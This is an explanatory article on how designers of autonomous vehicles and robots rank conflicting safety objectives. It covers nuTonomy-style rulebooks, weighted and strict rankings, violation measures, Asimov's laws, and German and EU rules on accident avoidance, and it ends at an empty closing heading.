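# Ranking Conflicting Safety Objectives in Autonomous Vehicles and Robots

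## Safety objectives that cannot all be met

An autonomous vehicle or robot senses its surroundings and acts in them without a human operator. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example. Other examples include some aircraft and ships, and robots that work in care homes. For safety, designers want such a machine to keep clear of pedestrians, protect the people on board, obey traffic law and stay out of the way of ambulances. It can usually do all of this at once, but sometimes it cannot meet every demand. A machine's decision rule is the procedure it uses to choose among possible actions, and much of the work of writing one is ranking these demands against each other.

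### How the machine picks an action

A self-driving car repeats the same loop many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) scan the scene, and software estimates where each car, cyclist and pedestrian may go over the next few seconds. Software called the planner then generates a set of trajectories, which are planned paths with the speeds along them, and chooses one. The car turns that trajectory into steering and braking, then starts again with fresh measurements.

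The system applies the decision rule when it selects an action. By then, it has already used sensor data and predictions to identify the options and their probable outcomes. A good rule therefore cannot correct errors in that earlier step. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, for example, it makes no difference how high pedestrians rank.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company's account of its own software, describes roughly this loop. A large learned model combines the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, and a separate layer in the car verifies them. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), that layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. So preferences between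 trajectories enter the software in at least two places, the checking layer and the learned model, which Waymo trains in simulation with rewards and penalties. Neither account covers what happens when every available path breaks at least one limit.

Some developers instead use a pure end-to-end system, in which a single neural network takes in raw images and puts out steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports a Waymo executive's warning that competitors increasingly rely on such systems, though Waymo has a commercial interest in that warning. An end-to-end network also favours some actions over others, but no line of code sets that preference, so an engineer who wants to change it has to change the training or add a check on the output.

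### What counts as a conflict

A safety objective is a single safety requirement for the machine, such as not hitting a pedestrian or not blocking an ambulance. To compare trajectories, the planner needs a violation measure for each objective, which is a number for how badly a trajectory breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They suggest measuring a speeding violation by the time the car spends above the limit.

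Two objectives conflict in a given situation when every trajectory available to the machine violates at least one of them. For example, a car on an empty road can both stay in its lane and avoid a collision, but it cannot do both if an obstacle appears in the lane too close for it to stop. The conflict might not have arisen if the car had been going more slowly.

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) gives a reason to doubt that better sensors and more cautious driving will eliminate conflicts between safety objectives. At 100 km/h, a passenger car needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer eight, and nobody can predict the movements of everyone nearby for that long. A car that tried to guarantee safety would have to dodge constantly. For example, drivers sometimes approach a stopped queue at speed and move into a turn lane at the last moment. Until then,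 the manoeuvre looks just like the start of a rear-end crash, but evading every such driver would itself be dangerous. Because such conflicts remain, the method of Censi and colleagues treats no situation as infeasible, and the machine must pick the least terrible outcome even if all of them are terrible.

### Three kinds of conflict

Safety can conflict with a traffic rule. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop must either hit it or cross a double solid line to steer around it. When there is no oncoming traffic, the choice is easy, and their rules rank avoiding the collision above respecting the line. Goodall borrows a less urgent case from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a fallen branch blocks a lane beside a double yellow line. A sensible driver checks for traffic and goes around, but a car programmed only to follow the law waits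 until somebody removes the branch.

These cases can have more than two options. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) compares five trajectories for a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle. The trajectory that ends in a collision ranks last. The one that makes the most progress passes the vehicle but never returns to the original lane, and it ranks below one that makes similar progress and does return. The order of the lesser objectives therefore affects which trajectory is chosen, even when the top objective is beyond dispute.

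Safety can be a reason both to obey a traffic rule and to break it. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a hypothetical highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. Keeping to the limit may raise the risk of a crash, but so may keeping up with the traffic.

One person's safety can also conflict with another's, whether they are a vehicle's occupants or outsiders (people outside the vehicle whom it may harm). A common example is a car moving over the centre line to give a cyclist more room. This makes the cyclist safer but slightly increases the risk to the car's occupants and anyone coming the other way. Goodall argues that any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics, so ordinary driving is full of ethical decisions that drivers rarely notice.

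The rarer form is a crash that nobody can prevent. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, puts an automated car on a two-lane bridge as an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can:

- drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves only one vehicle;
- hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate crash for both;
- try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course (unlikely) and produces a severe one if it does not.

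Going off the bridge spares everyone on the bus but harms the autonomous vehicle's occupants, so which option is safest depends on whose safety is meant.

Censi and colleagues consider a related case, in which the car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other. They put avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. This ranking is contestable because, applied literally, it would have the car accept a terrible crash that is someone else's fault to avoid a mild one that is its own.

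Finally, two safety procedures can conflict even when each works as intended. Mark Skoog, who led autonomy research at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, describes such a case in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). An aircraft may carry several safety monitors, separate programs that each watch for one hazard and can request control. One monitor may detect a second aircraft and request a turn, while another detects rock on that side and requests a turn the opposite way, towards the aircraft. Skoog calls this a "force fight". He compares the remedy, which NASA has built into software, to the cockpit convention that settles which of two pilots has the controls. Asking whose life matters more does little to resolve the conflict, because both hazards endanger the people on board. The software has to determine which collision would be worse and which monitor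 takes control.

### Settling the order in advance

When a cat runs into the road, a human driver glances around and decides on the spot whether there is room to swerve. An automated car's response, as Goodall points out, comes from logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier. If the driving software is trained rather than programmed by hand, its response is still shaped ahead of time, during training. Designers have time to think that a human driver lacks, and their decisions apply to every car that runs the software.

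Designers write a general order of objectives and leave the planner to apply it on the road, because listing the right action for every possible situation is, according to Halder and colleagues, cumbersome and often intractable. Ten objectives form 45 pairs and 968 larger combinations that might conflict, and the right action can also depend on the weather and the road. Goodall argues that before vehicles could rely on traffic law instead, someone would have to define words like "obstruction" and "safe" in terms a computer could apply while its sensors remain uncertain about what they detect.

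If a designer doesn't rank the objectives, the planner still outputs a trajectory every cycle, and the ranking is set by however the software happens to resolve the conflict. The car behind the fallen branch stays there because somebody coded the yellow line as an absolute limit, which puts it above finishing the trip. If two safety monitors disagree and nobody has specified which prevails, the outcome may depend on which command reaches the controls last.

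Designers can also give other road users' safety lower priority without deciding to, through their choice of what to measure. Many recent planners minimise risk as the automated vehicle estimates it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that this does not necessarily reduce the risk other road users face, and may even increase it.

Stopping whenever objectives conflict is also a way of ranking them. A car that stops in a narrow street and blocks an ambulance behind it has put its own stop above the ambulance's passage. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped or otherwise stable state a vehicle seeks when it cannot continue its trip. The risk in that state depends a good deal on where the vehicle is.

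A deliberate ranking can take several forms. In a strict (lexicographic) ranking, a lower objective is used only to choose between options that tie on every higher one. A partial ranking leaves some pairs of objectives unranked. A weighted sum multiplies each violation by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a single score.

In the case of the double solid line, a strict ranking with collisions on top means that even a slight reduction in the collision justifies any amount of driving on the wrong side. Designers may therefore add a tolerance, treating small differences on the higher objective as ties. Under a weighted sum, enough time over the line can outweigh a light bump. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) takes the weighted approach, combining costs for risk, mobility and comfort. Wongpiromsarn suggests the safety of property and the safety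 of animals as an example of a pair that one might leave unranked.

The right order may also change with the machine's task. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, notes that an ambulance on duty may put progress above keeping to its side of the road. The order can also change with the stakes. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes a small robot that reminds patients to take their medicine and has to balance doing good, preventing harm and respecting the patient's wishes. A learning program used cases that humans had already judged to derive the principle that the robot should challenge a patient's refusal only if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely damage the patient's welfare. The patient's wishes therefore outweigh a small loss of benefit but not a large one, which no fixed order of the three duties can express.

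### Asimov's laws as a ranked list

The best-known ranking of this sort comes from Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story "Runaround", which set out three laws for robots. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or to stand by while a person comes to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with either of the others. These exceptions make the list a strict ranking, because obedience matters only among actions that satisfy the First Law, and self-preservation only among actions that satisfy the first two laws.

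The ranking of Asimov's laws has some ugly consequences. In his story *The Bicentennial Man*, which Scientific American cites against the laws, bullies order a robot to take itself apart. It must comply because obedience ranks above survival and it cannot resist without hurting them.

The fault in "Runaround" is different. A robot on Mercury receives a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous to it, and circles the pool indefinitely. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) describes a stand-off between a weak pull from the Second Law and a strong one from the Third, which the makers had reinforced because the robot was expensive. Under the laws as written, however, the order should take priority over the robot's safety. The fictional engineers had built something closer to a weighted sum, which did not match the ranking they had announced.

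A deeper problem is that the First Law itself contains two requirements that can conflict. A robot must not injure a human, and it must not allow a human to come to harm through inaction. Asimov ranked the three laws but did not rank these two requirements. In his first robot story, the robot Robbie snatches a girl, Gloria, from the path of a tractor without slowing down, and knocks the breath out of her. Had he stood still, he would have let her die. Clarke reads this as Robbie judging breathlessness the lesser harm, which is surely right, but that judgement does not come from the wording of the law.

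The same problem arises with cars. Goodall observes that a literal reading of the First Law would prohibit hard braking, even to avoid a collision, because it gives the occupants whiplash. The argument can be extended, since the law also prohibits failing to brake if that allows the occupants to come to harm, which leaves the car with no permitted action.

Asimov tried several repairs. In one story, officials obtain robots without the inaction clause because ordinary robots keep "rescuing" people from brief and fairly harmless exposure to radiation. Clarke recounts the flaw that such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then be free to let it fall. A later novel keeps both demands but treats harm through action as worse than harm through inaction, other things being roughly equal. Elsewhere, Asimov's robots compare the number of people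 harmed, and may hurt one person to save more. These last two repairs conflict when a robot can save two people only by injuring a third. Comparing numbers favours the injury, while the ranking of action above inaction gives a reason against it but no threshold for how many lives would outweigh that reason.

Even a requirement to prevent harm can by itself fail to determine what a robot should do, as when two people are in equal danger and the robot can reach only one. A designer might also reasonably doubt that a delivery robot or a taxi should have this requirement at all. The First Law gives every robot a duty to rescue, which is a legal or moral duty to help a person in danger, but does not specify how much injury the robot may cause in fulfilling it.

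## Measuring violations and choosing the form of the ranking

Asimov's laws contain no quantities, so they can't be used to compare a girl losing her breath with her dying. Before engineers can rank objectives, they have to define a measure of violation for each one. They then choose whether the ranking will be strict, partial or a weighted sum. The measures come first because changing them can make the same ranking lead to different trajectories.

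### Scoring a broken rule

Censi and colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with a speed limit of 45 km/h. The crudest version is zero if the car stays below the limit throughout and one if it ever exceeds it. This works as long as the car can comply, but once it has to break the limit, every remaining trajectory scores one, and the measure doesn't distinguish 50 km/h from 90. Measuring the time above the limit instead favors trajectories that return to compliance quickly. Another version multiplies that time by the difference between the highest speed the car reaches and the limit.

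The last two versions can disagree. Suppose the limit is 45 km/h and a car can overtake either at 50 km/h, spending four seconds above the limit, or at 90 km/h, spending two. The faster pass is the smaller violation by time alone. Multiplying the time by the maximum excess gives 20 for the slower pass (four seconds times 5 km/h) and 90 for the faster one (two seconds times 45 km/h), which makes the slower pass the smaller violation. However, the product applies the top speed to the whole violation, so a car that reaches 90 km/h for an instant and otherwise holds 50 gets the same score as if it had driven at 90 throughout the violation. Adding up the excess moment by moment would fix this.

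For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A plain ban on collisions gives the planner no guidance once a collision is certain. Under the energy measure, it keeps braking, because halving the car's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. Energy is a rough measure of injury, though. It doesn't account for the victim's age or where the blow lands, and it is summed across people. If everyone struck absorbs the same share of the car's energy, hitting one person at 40 km/h scores the same as hitting four people at 20 km/h. A designer who thinks one of these is worse has to change the measure, because the ranking uses only the score.

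The company used a simpler measure, the car's expected speed at impact, when it tried out an unavoidable crash on its research car. The planner received data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and creeping towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s with its braking capped at 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. With every collision scored alike, the planner swerved into the other lane, where the longer path left more room to brake. (It stayed in its own lane when the engineers ranked collisions by fault.)

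Measures of lane keeping can miss important differences between violations. In the broken-down vehicle scenario of Halder and colleagues, two of the trajectories stray equally far over the line, but only one returns to its lane. Measuring only the greatest distance over the line gives both the same score. Measuring only time gives a wheel on the line the same score as a whole car in the oncoming lane for the same length of time. Halder and colleagues combine distance and duration, with a weight on duration. A small weight steers the planner towards shallow violations and a large one towards short violations, so setting the weight makes a trade-off before the objectives are ranked.

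When several people are involved, the engineer must also decide how to combine their scores. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) scores each moment for each pedestrian or vehicle, then the whole trajectory for each one, and finally the trajectory for all of them together. At each step the engineer can take the worst value, add the values up or use something in between. If a car passes five pedestrians and the engineer takes the worst value, then once the car has come too close to one of them, coming equally close to the other four does not worsen the score. Adding the values counts every encroachment, but it lets several slight ones outweigh one near miss.

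Averaging can also understate a violation. Halder and colleagues describe two requirements joined into one, where a trajectory breaks the first by 100 units and barely meets the second. One averaging measure reports a violation of 50, so meeting an unrelated requirement halves the recorded violation.

Yes/no rules are still in use. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) evaluates driving against 25 of them. The car breaks one if it comes within about 0.6 metres of a pedestrian or cyclist, and another requires a gap beside a cyclist that widens with speed. Such rules are easy to audit after a drive. But gaps of 5 and 60 centimetres break the first rule equally, so a planner guided only by that rule would have no reason to widen the gap from 5 to 60.

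The car's behaviour also depends on how finely an engineer divides an objective. *ScenicRules* has separate objectives for clearance ahead, to the left and to the right. A car squeezed between two lorries may not have room for full clearance on both sides, and a strict ranking with left above right would push it towards the right-hand lorry until it had full clearance on the left. If the engineer instead measured only the smaller of the two gaps, the car would centre itself.

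Engineers can also learn a measure, or a parameter such as the minimum clearance, from data on how people drive locally. Censi and colleagues say this never compromises safety, even if the data is malicious, because the safety rules stay at the top of the ranking. That is true only if the top rules do not depend on the learned values, and a minimum clearance from pedestrians is arguably a safety rule.

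### How a rulebook compares two trajectories

Censi and colleagues introduced the rulebook in 2019 as a finite set of rules with a pre-order on them. A rule is an objective together with its violation measure, written r(x) for a trajectory x, which includes the movements of the car and everyone around it. In a pre-order, every item ranks at least as high as itself, and if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. For any two rules, one may outrank the other, they may share a rank, or they may have no ranking between them.

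This order on the rules produces an order on the trajectories. Write x ≲ y for "x is at least as good as y" and r′ > r for "r′ outranks r". Then:

x ≲ y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y).

In words, x may do worse than y on any number of rules, as long as for each of those rules x does better on a more important one. If the rules are in a single order with no ties, this reduces to the strict ranking.

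Two trajectories tie only if they have the same score on every rule. They are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other. A slight improvement on any rule breaks a tie, but two incomparable trajectories can stay incomparable after one of them improves. Censi and colleagues also prove that the order on trajectories is transitive, so preferences never form a cycle and a planner can safely discard a trajectory once it finds a better one.

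### Four ways to deal with a parked car

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a conflict in Singapore's driving handbooks that a rulebook has to settle. One handbook advises a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. When a car is badly parked beside such a line, a driver can follow both rules only if the lane is wide enough for two cars with a metre between them.

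Censi and colleagues work through a simplified version with four trajectories and four rules. They score three of the rules as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the fourth by the length of the path.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: ends up stuck behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: passes inside the lane, too close | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
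| c: crosses the line, with enough room | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d: crosses the line by a longer route | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Their rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance fall in between and are not ranked against each other.

Trajectory a ranks last. It has the shortest path and, unlike c and d, stays in its lane, but the blockage rule outranks the rules on path length and lane keeping. Trajectory c ranks above d because they tie on the first three rules and c is shorter.

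The rulebook does not rank b against c. They tie on blockage, the only rule above clearance or lane keeping. Trajectory b does worse on clearance and c does worse on lane keeping, and neither rule outranks the other. Trajectory b is shorter, but path length ranks below both rules, and a lower rule never resolves a disagreement between higher ones. Trajectories b and d are incomparable for the same reason. A planner that follows this rulebook can therefore rule out a and d but has no basis for choosing between b and c.

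There are two ways to complete the ranking. With lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, so the car squeezes past inside its lane. With clearance above lane keeping, the order is c, d, b, a, so the car crosses the line. In the second case, even the long detour d ranks above b, because clearance is compared before path length.

nuTonomy tried both completions on its research car, a Renault Zoe, with a graded clearance measure: the number of metres by which the gap fell short of the required minimum. The planned paths differed as expected. With lane keeping first, the car stayed inside its lane and passed the stationary vehicle too closely, and with clearance first it crossed the lane boundary. The graded measure is useful even in the first case. Among the trajectories that stay in the lane, it favours the one that leaves the most room, whereas the yes/no version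 treats every gap below the minimum alike.

### Changing a rulebook without undoing it

Completing the ranking in this way is an example of priority refinement, which adds a ranking between two rules that had none. Censi and colleagues define two other operations. Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, using any function that increases with each violation, such as a sum with positive weights. Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones. They prove that all three operations preserve every strict preference the rulebook already had.

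Aggregating rules introduces weights. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats a weighted sum as the case in which all rules share a rank, and a strict ranking as the case in which every rule sits above or below every other. Under the 2019 definition, however, equal rank does not by itself allow trade-offs. Between two rules of equal rank, one trajectory beats another only if it does no worse on either rule, so a gain on one cannot offset a loss on the other until someone merges the rules and chooses the weights. nuTonomy's engineers did this for a car that had to change lane near an intersection because a stationary vehicle was in its way. They merged a penalty for changing lane too close to the intersection with a penalty for sharp turning, and the planned path changed with the weight they gave to turning.

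A new rule is required to go at the bottom of the rulebook, where it matters only between trajectories that tie on everything else and so cannot change an existing preference. Placing it elsewhere can change preferences. Suppose a horse is standing near the parked car and someone adds a rule against startling animals. If driving past would startle the horse and waiting would not, putting the rule at the top makes a, previously the worst trajectory, the best. If the rule is left unranked, a and b become incomparable, because b, which used to beat a, now does worse on a rule that nothing outranks.

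This is inconvenient in practice because a safety rule added after a crash may well belong near the top, where the theorem does not apply. Engineers would then need to recheck comparisons that the old rulebook got right. Censi and colleagues also envisage an international rulebook that each country extends with local rules, such as which side of the road to use. Such a rule can hardly rank below passenger comfort. One solution is to include a general rule about keeping to the correct side in the shared rulebook from the start, and let each country specify the side.

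### When weights work and when they fail

A weighted sum, w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + …, is easiest to justify for trade-offs between modest goods, such as comfort and progress. A passenger might accept slightly firmer braking to save ten seconds but not to save one. Weights can express this trade-off, but a strict ranking of comfort and progress cannot, whichever ranks first. Standard optimisation software also handles weighted sums easily, which helps explain why weighting is, according to Halder and colleagues, the most common way to set priorities in motion planning.

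Weights that suit one scene may not suit the next. Suppose a car gets 1 penalty point for each second over the lane line and 10 for each missing metre of clearance. To pass a parked hatchback, it can spend three seconds over the line, for 3 points, or stay in its lane and pass half a metre too close, for 5. It crosses the line because that penalty is lower. Passing a long lorry would take eight seconds over the line, for 8 points, so the car stays in its lane and passes too close, even though nobody chose to give lorries less room. Raising the weight on clearance corrects this case, but the problem returns with a long enough queue of parked vehicles. Halder and colleagues describe weights as highly dependent on the scenario and easy to misinterpret, and add that engineers often have to convert the measures to a common scale first.

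Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lexicographic Descent* that, outside special cases, a finite weighted sum allows trade-offs between priority levels, so giving collisions a heavy weight is not the same as ranking them first.

A weighted sum also cannot select some reasonable compromises, however the weights are tuned. For example, a vehicle might have three trajectories past an obstacle, each scored from 0 (no violation) to 10 on clearance and on lane keeping. The first scores 0 on clearance and 10 on lane keeping, the second scores 10 and 0, and the third, a compromise, scores 6 on both. None of them is better than another on both objectives, so a sensible designer might well want the compromise. But no choice of weights will select it, because the first two trajectories average 5 on each objective, so at least one of them always has a lower weighted total. The compromise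 lies on a non-convex part of the Pareto front, which is the set of options that can improve on one objective only by getting worse on another.

A strict ranking also skips the compromise and picks one of the extremes, so this is not an argument for one. A partial ranking at least keeps the compromise as a candidate, and the method of Xiao and colleagues would choose it. They sort rules into ranked classes and, within a class, compare trajectories by their worst violation, so a worst violation of 6 beats one of 10. In their example, the first of three trajectories involves a collision and is rejected immediately. The other two break only lesser rules, and the one with a worst score of 0.35 in the class containing lane keeping and the speed limit beats the one with 0.4.

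If only the worst violation counts, a trajectory that scores 6 and 6 ties with one that scores 6 and 0, although the second is plainly better. Taking the worst score is therefore not aggregation as Censi and colleagues define it, because their definition requires the merged score to rise with each violation.

### Strict rankings and Debreu's result

A strict ranking suits objectives that should never be sacrificed for gains on lower-ranked ones. When a pedestrian walks into the lane, a car may be unable to avoid a collision while staying in its lane and above the minimum speed. Xiao and colleagues would make the car slow down or leave the lane. Driving at the proper speed for longer should not make up for hitting the pedestrian, and a strict ranking ensures this without any tuning. It also makes decisions easier to explain, since an investigator can always identify the one objective that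 decided between two trajectories.

Its weakness, as with the double solid line, is that a trivial difference can decide the ranking. In an example from Halder and colleagues, violations of 3.005 and 100 on two objectives rank better than violations of 3.006 and 2. Xiao and colleagues use their ranking to grade driving, and a trajectory fails if any other is even slightly better. They warn that this could fail too large a share of trajectories. Ignoring differences smaller than a set tolerance would help in both cases.

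The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no single-number score can reproduce a strict ranking of two or more objectives when violations can take any value on a continuous scale.

To see why, assume that such a score exists and that lower is better. The higher-priority objective is collision severity, on a continuous scale, and the lower-priority one is whether the car crosses the line. At any given severity, not crossing must score lower than crossing, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different severities cannot overlap, because crossing at a lower severity must still score better than not crossing at a higher one. Every gap on the number line contains a fraction, so each severity could be matched with a different fraction. All the fractions can be put in a list, so the severities could be too. But no list can contain every point on a continuous scale,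 so the score cannot exist.

*Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) states that an uncountable set of options has a score exactly when some countable list of those options is dense in the order, meaning that an option from the list falls between any two others of different rank. The example fails this condition. Nothing falls between crossing and not crossing at the same severity, so each severity would need its own entry and the list could not be countable.

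A strict ranking is still coherent, because a planner can compare any two trajectories one objective at a time, but standard optimisation software minimises a single number. Penlington and colleagues show that, for any given pair of trajectories, a weighted sum reproduces the strict order if the weights fall steeply enough from each level to the next. In general, though, no fixed set of weights works for every pair.

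The obstacle disappears if each violation has only a limited number of levels. Halder and colleagues suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h might as well count as the same violation, while 10 km/h is much more serious. An engineer can then write the violation levels side by side as the digits of one number. For the car behind the broken-down vehicle, the digits stand for collision, lack of progress and lane departure, in that order. The five trajectories become 011, 012, 013, 050 and 140, and the trajectory with the smallest number is best. Each number is a weighted sum of the levels, with weights of 100, 10 and 1. Comparing these sums gives a strict ranking, because no digit can grow large enough to outweigh the one to its left. The method works best with few levels, because five objectives with 100,000 levels each would need 25 digits, and the usual computer format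 for decimals holds about 16.

### Leaving some pairs open

A partial ranking works best as a document that several parties share. Censi and colleagues argue that the priorities for safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, rather than from engineers. The rest could then vary between manufacturers. They put human safety at the top and regard the order of the other groups of rules as open to discussion. A partial ranking lets a regulator fix the priorities it can justify without having to invent reasons for the others.

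However, it is not yet a full decision rule because, as Halder and colleagues note, a rulebook can leave several incomparable solutions, just as b and c both remain in the parked-car case. Arbitrary details of the code would then determine how closely the car passes, and the planner might switch between the two solutions from one cycle to the next. nuTonomy's developers therefore resolved the open pairs before the planner used the ranking.

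Designers can also combine the forms by ranking groups of rules strictly and weighting the rules inside each group. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. The team estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200, arranged in about a dozen ranked groups. Ranking 200 rules individually would mean settling 19,900 pairs, whereas twelve groups have only 66. The strict order between groups prevents the car from trading collision avoidance for comfort, and the weights can handle small trade-offs within a group. The most consequential choice may then be which group a rule goes into. If clearance from parked cars is in a group above lane keeping, the car will cross the line to keep a metre away. If the two share a group, the car balances them by weight and may give a hatchback more room than a lorry.

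## Rankings already fixed by law

Censi and colleagues wanted regulators, rather than engineers, to set the priorities for safety and liability. Germany set a few of them in 2021, and the European Union followed in 2022. Anyone seeking approval for a driverless vehicle in these jurisdictions must follow their rules, but the rules are short and leave many objectives unranked.

### The German act, clause by clause

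Section 1e(2) of Germany's Road Traffic Act lists what a driverless vehicle must be able to do before it can operate in an approved area. Among other things, it needs an accident-avoidance system. As Kirchmair (2023) explains in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, that system must:

- be designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- take account of the importance of different legal interests when harm to one or another is unavoidable, with the protection of human life having the highest priority;
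- give no further weight to personal characteristics when every option endangers human life.

The duty to avoid and reduce harm has no set measure for violations, so a designer could count the people struck, estimate their injuries or add up the energy of the impact.

A "legal interest" is anything the law protects, such as life, health or property. The act ranks life first, so the system must protect a pedestrian's life over a parked car, but the act does not rank the other interests. If the system must choose between breaking someone's leg and wrecking a shopfront, it only has to take account of the importance of health and property.

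The clause also sets no probability below which a risk to life stops taking priority over property. Applied as a strict ranking, it would require a car to destroy any amount of property to remove the slightest chance of a death, although many such cases are excluded because the clause applies only when some harm is unavoidable. Kirchmair argues that a law addressed to software needs numbers, and that general rules like these leave manufacturers a lot of freedom.

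The ban on weighing personal characteristics is broader in the German text than in Kirchmair's English translation, which refers to "harm" to human life. The German text, which Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) reproduce in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, uses *Gefährdung*, meaning endangerment. The ban therefore applies when lives are at risk, not only when a death is certain.

Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the act does not define "personal characteristic". Age and sex are clear cases, but they doubt that obeying the law at a given moment is a characteristic in the same sense. The act therefore does not settle whether a car that must endanger either a jaywalker or someone crossing legally may consider which of them is obeying the law.

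The same section also ranks traffic law above finishing the trip. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that a vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. If going around a fallen branch were illegal, the car would have to stop behind it. It could then propose manoeuvres to its technical supervisor, a person who can approve them remotely. The car must check every manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse any that would endanger people. This is close to the order of Asimov's first two laws, which put avoiding harm to people above obeying orders.

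### Occupants and outsiders

In 2022 the transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr) added technical detail in a decree, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). One provision, known as the "Mercedes rule", applies when a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside. The car must not give protecting those people lower priority than protecting its occupants. Kirchmair describes the rule as a response to a Mercedes representative, who had announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety ahead of that of others, such as pedestrians.

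The rule prohibits only ranking occupants above outsiders. A designer may still rank outsiders first or rank the two groups equally. In a weighted sum, an outsider's risk of death would need at least as much weight as an occupant's.

Weighting everyone's risk equally still leaves a problem when a car carrying four people has one pedestrian in its path, because adding up the risks favours the four occupants. Favouring them complies with the decree if it compares one person with another, but arguably not if it compares the two groups, and the wording fits either reading. The rule also doesn't apply when no lives are at stake, so it doesn't prevent a car from sparing its passenger whiplash in a way that breaks a cyclist's arm. Only the general duty to reduce harm covers that case.

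The decree also requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by an evasive manoeuvre that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone else. Read literally, this neither requires nor expressly prohibits swerving towards one person to miss several.

A more ordinary conflict arises on a shuttle bus with standing passengers, who may fall if it brakes hard for a pedestrian. When passengers are standing or unbelted, the decree caps acceleration in regular operation at 2.4 m/s² on level ground. If the cap includes braking, as its purpose suggests, a shuttle at 30 km/h needs more than 14 metres to stop within that limit. Hard emergency braking, at 8 m/s², would stop it in just over four. The decree provides that a vehicle may have to exceed the cap, depending on the danger to occupants and people outside, but it doesn't specify how much risk of a fall is acceptable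 to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

It is more exact about prediction and right of way. When the car predicts how others will move, it must assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s². When it has to give way, it must normally stay more than three seconds from a calculated collision with whoever has priority.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs EU-wide approval of fully automated driving systems, contains similar rules. Under Annex II, which Kirchmair quotes, the system must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise the risks to occupants and other road users. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, it may not weigh personal characteristics. It also may not prioritise the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside.

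The annex adds that the system "should" take account of how vulnerable road users are. This is easy to apply to a cyclist and a lorry driver, whose vulnerability depends mostly on their vehicles. But an elderly pedestrian may be more vulnerable because of age, which is a personal characteristic.

*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) cites a related example from the philosopher Patrick Lin. A car that minimises injury might steer towards a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the cyclist with the helmet is more likely to survive. The vulnerability clause seems to favour this choice, and the ban on weighing personal characteristics prevents it only if wearing a helmet counts as a personal characteristic.

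### Amendments, Britain and the United Nations

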